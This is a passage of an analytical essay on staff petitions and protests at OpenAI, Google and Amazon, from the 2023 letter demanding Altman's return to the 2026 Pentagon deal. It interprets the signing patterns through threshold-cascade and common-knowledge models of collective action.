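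Those shares gave staff a direct interest in the outcome. Employees were selling some of them to Thrive and possibly other investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and no money had changed hands. Shontell considered it "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Sohail cites Business Insider figures showing that salaries typically started at $300,000 and share packages were worth $2 million over four years, with some people getting much more.

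The share sale explains why employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why any one of them signed. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million if the sale collapsed, and one more signature raises the chance of saving it by one in 10,000. Signing is then worth $100 to the engineer, which is enough to justify a few seconds' work if signing is safe, but not enough to justify risking a career. The sale could therefore lead hundreds of people to sign only because the executives' signatures and Microsoft's offer had already removed most of the risk.

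### Loyalty, money, anger and a company about to fall apart

The three engineers who resigned on Friday are the best evidence of loyalty to Altman and Brockman, or at least of strong feeling, because they quit before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But there were only three, and no other signer gave up as much. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that one employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff had millions of dollars at stake.

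Anger at the board is easier to explain. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without giving staff a reason they could assess, and people trying to reverse the decision were surprised at how little the board did to win anyone over. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, also describes how the directors failed to persuade executives and employees. Someone could be angry about this without admiring Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused to sign the letter, agreed with its signers that the board should resign.

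Sworn testimony suggests another motive, keeping the company from falling apart. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to save OpenAI from being destroyed, and he confirmed at the same trial that he had written the memo about Altman's lying (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He had also testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares. Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She still backed his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart (Particle, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*).

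Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the jury something similar. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

These witnesses testified in a lawsuit two or more years later, and each had a reputation to protect. Murati in particular had to explain why she had publicly supported a man whose conduct she had documented for his critics. Kuran would be wary of such recollections, but three people with different interests gave much the same reason.

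That reason also depends on what other people do. If only five employees had threatened to leave, OpenAI would have been in no danger, and Campbell would have had no reason to sign. As hundreds more threatened to leave, staying behind without Altman looked worse and bringing him back looked more urgent. Employees in this position have thresholds in Granovetter's sense even if they aren't afraid of anyone. The threat of mass resignation gave people who had doubts about Altman a good reason to join the campaign for his return.

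It is unclear how many of the signers would really have left. "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," a former employee told Business Insider. Staff regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and a current employee said that no one wanted to work there. Yet DailyAI's summary of the same report also describes employees as ready to leave, probably for AI start-ups rather than Microsoft. Rival companies were already trying to recruit them. The directors could not tell how many signers meant the threat, and they had to consider what would be left of OpenAI if even a third did.

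Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the standoff. That is probably right, but the letter was not the only pressure on the board. Investors were exploring legal action, and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI around Altman. Murati had predicted that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

### Pressure to sign and one refusal

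Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressed to sign. The pressure would have increased as the list grew. When 505 of 770 people had signed, the 265 who had not included people who were asleep, so someone who abstained would not have stood out. By the end of Monday only 23 names were missing, and anyone with a staff directory could work out whose they were. It was also plausible by then that Altman would soon be back in charge.

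Fear of being on that short list can't easily explain how the letter began, because no such list existed on Sunday night. It better explains the last hundred or so signatures.

In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview, Aschenbrenner explained why he refused to sign the letter. According to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the directors should go but objected to details of the letter, especially that it did not call for the new board to be independent. Staff did ask for two new lead independent directors, so he presumably wanted more than that. He also said there was pressure to sign.

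He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage were poor. After a serious security incident he shared it with the board, and he said the company gave him an official warning for doing so. Later a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and security and about whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as saying the lawyer also asked about "what I was up to during the OpenAI board events". OpenAI then dismissed him for leaking information, citing a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything confidential from it, and that the company told him he would only have received a warning if not for the security memo. He was about to qualify for shares worth close to $1 million. He said OpenAI offered him the shares if he signed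 its exit papers, and he declined.

This is one side's account, and even in it the refusal to sign isn't the reason for the dismissal. The lawyer's question connects the two. It suggests that months later someone at the company still wanted to know what people had done that weekend, which is what an employee who signed out of caution would have feared.

Zvi argues that if those who refused to sign were later frozen out, many others probably signed to protect themselves, so 95% approval "becomes meaningless". The inference about self-protection is reasonable, but calling the figure meaningless goes too far. Later reprisals could have influenced signatures in November only if people expected them, and about 500 people signed before it was clear which side would win. The letter is good evidence that most of the staff wanted the board's decision reversed, but poor evidence of how many trusted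 Altman.

One group of safety researchers seems to have been much less willing to sign than other employees. Someone in an online discussion compared the list of signatories with an OpenAI safety paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of AI models. The paper had ten authors, one of whom had left the company. Five of the other nine had signed, at a time when about 90% of all employees had. If each of the nine had independently had a 90% chance of signing, the probability of five or fewer signatures would be less than 1%. But they were close colleagues who probably talked to each other, somebody picked out this paper after the list existed, and some of the missing authors may have signed later.

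The low rate might mean that these researchers agreed with the board more than others did. Abstaining might also have been easier for them, since someone whose four nearest colleagues haven't signed feels less exposed than the only abstainer on a sales team. Both explanations fit Centola and Macy's account of protests spreading, or failing to spread, team by team.

### Cascade or common reaction

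The published counts of 505, 700 and 747 signatures don't show how many people would have signed alone, because they fit two very different hypothetical companies. At the first, 747 people want to sign as soon as they see the letter, whoever else has signed. The count rises only because they see it at different times, 505 of them by Monday morning, another 195 by early afternoon and the last 47 later. At the second, only 20 people would sign unprompted. Another 60 will sign once they see those 20 names, 150 more once they see 80, and 275 more once they see 230, which brings the total to 505. Seeing 505 names is enough for another 195 people, and seeing 700 is enough for the last 47.

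Signing slowed towards the end, which could happen in either a common reaction or a cascade. Of the 265 people who hadn't signed when the count was 505, about three-quarters had done so by the early afternoon. About two-thirds of the remaining 70 signed over the rest of the day, a much longer period. The last signers might be people who were travelling or ill if this was a common reaction, whereas in a cascade they would be the most reluctant.

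Threshold models usually predict a slow start, so evidence of one would be more informative. But the first public count of signatures was already 490, so any slow start had ended before journalists began counting. It may even have happened on X two days earlier. If the hearts employees posted there persuaded hesitant colleagues that most staff supported Altman, a cascade could have finished on Saturday night. The 700 people who signed the letter would then appear to have made an obvious choice independently.

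Better data may still exist. Brockman said that the rush to sign briefly crashed Google Docs, so the signatures were apparently in a shared document, which would normally keep a history of changes. The most useful record would show when each person first opened the letter as well as when they signed. If colleagues had no influence, people would usually have signed soon after opening it, however many names were there. In a cascade, many would have opened it early, left, and come back to sign once the list was longer.

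Accidents of timing would also help show whether seeing other signatures led staff to sign. An engineer who was on a flight on Sunday night might have first seen the letter with 500 names, while a teammate with similar opinions might have seen it with 30. If people who happened to see the letter late signed more readily than comparable colleagues who saw it early, the names probably made a difference. Private messages from before Monday could show who already wanted Altman back.

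Without such data, the most plausible reading is that the letter reflected both existing willingness to sign and influence from colleagues. It is hard to see how a cascade could bring in 500 people overnight unless many of them were willing from the start. But Campbell's reason for signing depended on what her colleagues would do, Sutskever changed sides after a weekend of growing pressure from staff, and others said they felt pressure too. The revolt could have begun with several hundred people who needed no persuading, then become nearly unanimous because colleagues influenced one another.

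### A revolt against the overseers

The directors who dismissed Altman were responsible for overseeing him. Whether or not their decision was right, their job included dismissing a chief executive they no longer trusted, and the staff made that impossible. The largest revolt in the history of AI labs removed a check on a company's leader, so it is weak evidence that staff would revolt against that leader.

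Staff had to judge the decision without seeing the case for it, because the directors didn't publish Sutskever's memo or explain it to employees. The two insiders who knew most about that case then signed the letter. A colleague could reasonably have thought that if even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, now wanted him back, the board's reasons must have been bad. This is how an informational cascade works, and here it would have misled people, because Sutskever had changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal. Asked in his deposition about one of the episodes in the memo, he admitted relying on second-hand knowledge but said he hadn't since learned any facts that changed his view.

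Murati's silence may have mattered even more. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and didn't realise that "she was the wind". Toner has an interest in spreading the blame for a decision that went badly. Murati testified that her complaints were entirely about management, so she may never have wanted Altman to go.

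Murati's signing of the letter was preference falsification if she hid her view out of fear of what colleagues or Altman would do, but not if she sincerely thought Altman's return was the least bad option. The same goes for Campbell. Their colleagues could not tell which was true from a list of names, and Murati was the person best placed to make them doubt. If she had told staff on Friday what she had told Sutskever, many might still have wanted Altman back, but they would have had some idea of why the board had acted.

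The unity didn't last. Six months later, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted the company's turmoil with the "model of unity" it had seemed to be during the revolt. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI later disbanded both of its long-term safety teams, including Campbell's, and she and about half of her team left the company.

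## Tech staff petitions from Project Maven to Google's 2026 Pentagon deal

OpenAI's directors gave way after nearly the whole company had signed a letter. Google's leaders gave up a military contract in 2018 after only about 7% of their staff had signed one. In 2026 they agreed to a much broader military deal despite a new letter signed by less than 1% of staff. Other protests at Google and Amazon don't fit the explanation that the second Google letter failed because it was smaller.

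### Project Maven

In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. An organiser using the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that objections began around that September. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the contract, and some of their members had complained through official channels without success. They then described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. The strength of the response surprised them, and Kim says they felt empowered when they saw how many colleagues agreed.

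They helped write an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. It got about 100 signatures on the first night and 1,000 within the next day. That same day Google held a company-wide meeting, where a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice staff had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask the question was her voice. Another 500 or 600 staff signed that day, and about 1,000 signed the day after.

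By 4 April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. It had nearly 4,000 in May (Gizmodo, 2018, *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*) and nearly 5,000 in the final count (Kowitt, 2019, *Inside Google's Civil War*). Google had 70,000 employees, according to an April 2018 news report, *3,000 Google employees 'sign letter protesting company's work with the Pentagon'*.

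About half of the signatures therefore came in roughly the first two days. The rush after a quiet night could have been a cascade, or many people may only have seen the letter the next morning. A Google spokesman said that most of the early signers had signed before the company could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. If so, many may have been reacting to the same alarming news rather than to each other. The jump after the meeting is slightly better evidence of influence, because everyone there could hear colleagues challenging the founders in public, but Brin's answer also gave staff a new reason to be angry.

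Staff kept the protest going for months through Google's internal forums. They submitted questions about Maven for every company meeting and voted them to the top of the list. They also joked about it so often on an internal meme site that, according to Kim, managers began using the memes to measure discontent. Management held three two-hour meetings about Maven, open to any employee. Then in April the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further military work. Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but Kim says Google privately expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

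About a dozen people had resigned by mid-May, according to Gizmodo, and Tarnoff puts the eventual total in the dozens. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. Google also published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that in October Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying that the work might conflict with those principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security clearances.

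Pichai later played down the petition, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum." He said he had listened to the people who were building AI, but this did little to deny the protest's influence, since senior engineers had been among the first to object. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research that partly credits journalists, because staff leaked information about Maven and press coverage added to the pressure. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, so the protest affected Google's actions more than what the Pentagon received.

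### Dragonfly, the walkout and Amazon's climate letter

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. Two of them complained in an email to colleagues that relying on staff to fight each bad project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, believed he was the sixth or seventh person to give Dragonfly as a reason for quitting. By the end of the year Google had told everyone on the project that they would move to other work.

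The walkout of 1 November 2018 was far larger, with about 20,000 people in 50 cities taking part. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company found credible. Rubin disputed the report. Google met only one of the organisers' demands, ending forced arbitration, which had required employees to settle disputes with the company privately. It did not give workers the seat on the board that organisers had also demanded.

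Joining the walkout was unusually safe because Pichai had sent staff a supportive memo beforehand and the chief financial officer walked out with her own team. Some organisers resented the executives' support because they thought it was an attempt to pass the walkout off as an approved company event.

In April 2019, more than 4,500 Amazon employees signed a letter urging the company to do more about climate change, including ending its cloud services for oil and gas companies. They signed by name on a public web page. Amazon had about 650,000 employees, most of them in warehouses. In September, the day before a planned staff walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040, but it kept its oil and gas customers.

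| Protest | People taking part | Share of workforce | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven letter, 2018 | nearly 5,000 | about 7% | let the contract lapse |
| Google, Dragonfly letter, 2018 | about 1,400 | about 2% | ended the project |
| Google, walkout, 2018 | about 20,000 | at most a fifth | met one demand |
| Amazon, climate letter, 2019 | over 4,500 | under 1% | made a climate pledge, kept oil and gas clients |
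| Google, classified work letter, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% | signed the deal and kept it |

The biggest protest won one fairly narrow change, while the Dragonfly letter, signed by less than a tenth as many people, preceded the end of an entire project. But the protests had different aims, and the companies had other reasons for some of what they did.

The threshold model predicts how many people will join a protest. Whether the company yields depends on what it would lose by refusing. Suppose n people sign, a share q of them would quit if the company refused, and each departure would cost it h. If yielding would cost the company V, then, leaving bad publicity aside, it should yield when

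n × q × h > V.

If 5,000 people sign a petition, 1% of them are ready to quit and each departure costs $1 million, refusing the petition would cost the company $50 million. That is more than a $9 million contract, but much less than $250 million a year. A walkout by 20,000 people who would never quit adds nothing to the left side of the formula, though it can still embarrass the company. V can also rise because of what a government or a rival does, even if staff feel the same as before.

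### The dismissals of 2019 and 2024

In April 2019 two organisers of the walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of punishing them for it. Stapleton said her managers told her she would be demoted and backed down only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating. A couple of hundred employees gathered in New York for a sit-in on 1 May, but both women left the company within months. In November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had repeatedly broken data security rules. The US labour board later accused Google of illegally firing some of the activists it dismissed that year.

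Google dismissed more people in 2024, when it fired 50 after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Workers in the campaign demanded in The Nation (2024) that Google stop retaliating against colleagues who spoke out.

Nobody has measured how either round of dismissals affected later protest at Google. The best counts come from Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests and organising across the industry. According to Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*, the archive recorded nearly 70 workplace actions by US tech workers in 2021, compared with one in 2012, and more than 80% of the past decade's actions had happened since 2019. The 2019 dismissals clearly did not end protest in the industry, but these figures cover many companies and can't show how much protest there would have been at Google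 if it had fired no one.

Organisers' tactics also changed. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, who work on the archive, found that tech workers formed 12 unions in 2021, more than in any earlier year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). Nedzhvetskaya thought people had become more realistic since 2018 about how hard it is to organise alone. Workers can organise an open letter in a few days, while a union takes much longer to build but remains in place for the next dispute.

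There is even less evidence about the aftermath of 2024. In The New York Times' *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* (2025), Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers, said that crackdowns were "driving the organizing underground, but people are organizing". A count of public protests would miss this organising. At least one person still spoke out publicly. A year after the dismissals, Jackson (2025), who had worked at Google for over 20 years, published an appeal to colleagues under her own name.

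### The April 2026 letter and the deal

In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, although staff at OpenAI and Google had signed a joint letter in February 2026 supporting Anthropic's limits.

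On Monday 27 April Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. The Next Web reported more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, and AFP reported more than 600. Google signed its deal with the Pentagon a few hours later, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Six hundred signers would be about 0.3% of the roughly 183,000 people Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed at the end of 2024. The Maven letter had gained about 600 names in the hours after one meeting.

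A week after the deal, the letter had grown to around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

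The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, and that some hadn't heard of the letter either, because Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating. René Mayrhofer, a director who resigned in June, similarly wrote that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company", according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). By contrast, Google had invited every employee to a two-hour discussion in 2018.

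### Turner's attempt to find one person Google couldn't lose

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had been trying to prevent the deal since February. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he says he didn't expect another petition to work, or even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers. He thought a few people who were very hard to replace might be enough. In the formula, this trades a large n for a very large h.

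Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. He used a petition to show Dean that staff would back him. He first posted a message about the Pentagon's demands in DeepMind's discussion channel, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He then wrote to them privately and, with help from friends, had about 250 signatures within a day or two. He could tell from the hearts whom it was safe to ask, which matters at a company that discourages open organising.

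Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon instead of simply refusing. It called for limits on autonomous targeting and mass profiling, and for a review body appointed by the chief scientist. Managers could overrule this body, but AI staff would hear about it in a yearly report. Over lunch in March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and members of their teams told Turner that an answer would take months. Google signed the deal before he got one, and Turner resigned. His departure became public in July, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

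Turner wanted to rely on one person because he thought a larger group would be easy to break up. Suppose five senior researchers each promise to quit if the other four do. Pichai only has to persuade one of them to stay. If that person accepts a $15 million bonus, the other four no longer have enough company to go through with it. The company can start this kind of reverse cascade cheaply if it knows whom to approach.

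Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, along with more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI. Turner infers from the weakness of the contract that Dean never threatened to leave over it. That is plausible, but Dean could also have made a private threat that failed. He left Google later in the summer and hasn't said publicly that the deal was the reason.

Others left more openly. Mayrhofer said management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch told a journalist in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, and resigned in October. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned the same month, having used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She told the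 BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched (王 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the interview). Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

### Why the outcome was different

Google's workforce had more than doubled since Maven. If people's thresholds had stayed the same, a bigger workforce should have produced more signatures, but there were only a fifth as many. A bigger workforce does raise the number of signatures needed to move anyone waiting for a certain share of colleagues to sign. Matching the 7% who signed in 2018 would have taken nearly 13,000 names.

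Staff also found it harder to reach one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and the social network on which that protest began. The 2026 letter may have stalled partly because staff didn't see their colleagues' signatures, which is also why most petitions on public websites stall.

The dismissals probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. Firing the most visible protesters removes some of the people who would sign first, and in the threshold model, losing one of them can be enough to stop a letter. But a shortage of early signers doesn't seem to have been the main problem in 2026. Hundreds of people, including some vice presidents, signed before the deal, and Turner and Kirsch criticised it openly while they still worked at Google. The firings may have done more to discourage people who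 would have joined only after a few thousand others had.

The job market had become much worse for many engineers. Mazo told Tech Policy Press in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that repeated layoffs since late 2022, and the promise that AI can automate programming, had changed tech workers' position. People who doubt they could find another job have more to lose by signing, and their threats to quit are less believable. This is consistent with the low turnout across Google as a whole, but it applies much less to AI researchers, because companies were still competing fiercely to hire them.

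Google also had much more to lose by refusing the deal in 2026. In 2018 it could let a small contract expire, but by 2026 the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from military contractors for refusing similar terms. Rivals had already accepted those terms, so Google's managers could argue that a refusal would not keep AI out of classified work. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). V in the formula had therefore risen sharply, and even a letter as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

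Timing also weakened the letter. Staff had about three months to put pressure on Google over Maven, and by the end some of them had begun to lose hope. The 2026 letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed its agreement with the government. From then on, staff were asking him to break it, which is harder than declining to renew an agreement.

### Has employee power waned?

Current and former Google employees told Beatrice Nolan that staff have much less influence than they had in 2018. The 2026 deal supports their view, but two contracts are a small sample, and so much else had changed that Google might have signed even if its staff had kept their influence.

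Belfield's analysis gives a more specific way to test the claim, because it attributes the successes of AI activists up to 2019 to a shared culture and a shortage of skilled people. Belfield quotes Hassabis saying in 2019 that there weren't enough AI researchers to go around, so individual researchers "have a lot of power". Belfield warned that this could change as universities trained more people and the field grew too large for everyone to know one another. On military AI, employees had in effect become a third party whose agreement managers and the government needed.

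By 2026 Google's managers and the government evidently didn't need most employees to agree. But some tech workers are still in short supply. JS Tan told The New York Times that AI researchers had replaced app and web developers as some of the industry's most sought-after workers. So most engineers at Google seem to have lost power, but it is much less certain that its leading AI researchers have.

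Staff have also had some less obvious successes since 2018. The New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protested. Google employees' signatures on the legal brief added to their worries. Turner also notes that Google later stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. At OpenAI, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal after staff and customers objected, and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

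In May 2026, DeepMind's British staff sought a more lasting way to organise than a letter, asking Google to recognise two unions that would represent about 1,000 people, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the 98% vote in favour was only among members of one of the unions. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks that could still lead to recognition, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

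Google's leaders were evidently willing to lose Turner and Mayrhofer, but when Dean decided to leave, Pichai tried to keep him, according to Turner. This complicates the common claim that Google's leaders no longer fear losing staff. As far as outsiders know, no group of researchers as valuable as Dean threatened to leave together before the company signed, so the events of 2026 don't show what such a threat would have done.

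## Letters built to show staff where their colleagues stand

Some researchers at DeepMind never heard about the letter that Google employees sent their chief executive in April 2026. But a letter can stall even when everyone has read it, because each reader has to guess what the others will do. The game theorist Michael Chwe worked out what people need to know about one another before they will act together.

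In Granovetter's model, people watch how many others have joined, so someone has to go first. In Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), people instead tell some of their contacts what they would be willing to do, and then everyone decides at once. Two people who would each sign only if the other did can then sign together. Chwe assumes that people join only if they are certain that enough others will.

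### Why private knowledge isn't enough

Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla, would each sign a letter if one of the others did. Ana and Ben have both told Carla this in private, but Carla has told them nothing and they haven't talked to each other. Carla knows that all three are willing, but Ana and Ben each know only that they themselves are, so neither signs. Carla can predict this, so she doesn't sign either. An organiser who has quietly sounded out a whole department may be in Carla's position.

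Suppose there is a fourth researcher, Dev, and each of the four would sign only if two others did. Ana and Carla have each talked to Ben and Dev, but not to each other, and Ben and Dev haven't talked to each other. Ana knows that Ben and Dev are willing, which would be enough for her to sign if she could count on them. But for all she knows, Carla would never sign. In that case Ben would know of only one willing colleague, Ana, and wouldn't sign. So Ana can't count on Ben, and for the same reason she can't count on Dev. The other three are in the same position, so nobody signs, although all four are willing and each knows of two others who are.

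The result changes if the same number of conversations take place between different pairs. If Ana, Ben and Carla have all talked to one another, and Dev has talked only to Carla, the first three sign. Each of them knows that the other two are willing, and that those two know this about each other. Dev knows only that Carla is willing and therefore doesn't sign.

Ana, Ben and Carla now have common knowledge of their willingness. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of two co-workers at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both, and each would get off only if the other did. One of them hears the shout and sees the other look up, but stays on the bus, unsure whether the other knows they both heard it.

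People can know that everyone is willing to act and still do nothing. *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) describes five people in a ring who write on their neighbours' Facebook pages, where those neighbours' other friends can read the posts. Each would join a protest if three others did, and each learns from the posts that all five are willing. But each person sees only part of the network and can't tell whether the two people on the far side of the ring have read about each other, so nobody joins.

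Certainty is a lot to ask, and real people take chances. Korkmaz and colleagues give a person 1 for joining a protest that is big enough, −z for joining one that is too small, and 0 for staying at home. Someone willing to gamble on these terms would join if the probability of a big enough protest was above

z/(1 + z).

If failure is as bad as success is good, z is 1 and a person needs to be more than 50% sure that the effort will succeed. If failure is 19 times as bad, they need to be more than 95% sure. Someone reading an online petition about taxes can guess whether enough others will sign, but an employee whose visa depends on the job may want something close to common knowledge.

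Common knowledge can also help letters succeed that would fail in Granovetter's model. At one of the hypothetical ten-person labs, one employee would sign alone and two would sign after two others had, so the letter stalled at one name. If those two talk to each other, each can see that the other's signature would be the second, so they sign together, and eventually all ten employees sign. Chwe concludes that simple threshold models overstate how fragile protests are, because in them information flows only from earlier participants to later ones.

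The evidence from real protests is indirect. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* discusses the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. People with a close friend among the potential volunteers were more likely to take part, but having an acquaintance among them made no difference. McAdam thought close friends have more influence. Chwe's explanation is that close friends tend to share friends, so the whole circle knows who is willing and knows that the others know. Researchers could test this by asking participants whether their friends in the protest knew one another. In Chwe's simulations, close-knit ties worked better than scattered ones when people needed only a few companions, but worse when they needed many.

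A forum that everyone reads creates common knowledge much faster than private conversations. A company that wants to avoid a revolt can therefore close the shared forums without restricting private conversation. Chwe notes that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication. When Google shut many of its internal mailing lists, it made common knowledge harder to create, whatever its reason.

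According to Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, communication helps people coordinate in exactly two ways, by telling later joiners about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among people who would join at the same stage. An ordinary list of signatures does the first well, but it doesn't help 50 people who are all waiting for one another. Organisers of staff letters have to find some other way to help them.

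### Anonymous signatures that someone has checked

In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would agree first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives the letter's stated purpose as "to create shared understanding and solidarity", which fits Chwe's argument that collective action depends on common knowledge.

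Signers could stay anonymous in public, but the organisers checked that each one was a current Google or OpenAI employee. About half of the first 450 gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They promised to delete the data they used for checking, and they acknowledged two verification errors.

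These choices all lower the threshold for signing. Anonymity removes most of the penalty for signing, so people who would otherwise wait for hundreds of colleagues can sign immediately. Verification makes the total believable to people who can't see the names. Because the organisers were outsiders, nobody at either company had to risk their job by starting the letter.

The published counts grew quickly. The Saturday figures come from mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). As a blog, mr-branding is a weaker source than the others, but its figures fit the trend. Fortune (2026) gave a combined total in March.

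| Date | Google | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, 5:30pm in California | over 160 | over 40 | Axios |
| About Friday 27 February | almost 400 | over 50 | Engadget |
| Saturday 28 February | 573 | 93 | mr-branding |
| 10 March | nearly 900 together | | Fortune |

In about two days the number of signers more than tripled at Google and more than doubled at OpenAI. Over the next ten days, a little over 200 more people signed. The early growth could have been a cascade, but the dispute was also in the news all weekend, and many people may have heard about the letter late. By Saturday about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company had signed. At OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 staff, the share was at least 0.9%.

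Colleagues also learn less from an anonymous signature. An engineer who needs to see three teammates sign learns nothing useful from a total of 450 in which half the names are missing. The total also doesn't show how many people would do something riskier, since those who sign anonymously may be the ones who would never sign openly. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter about the dangers of the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Six years earlier, more than four times as many had signed the Amazon climate letter by name. A manager who compares the two could reasonably conclude that Amazon's staff had become more frightened, less united or both.

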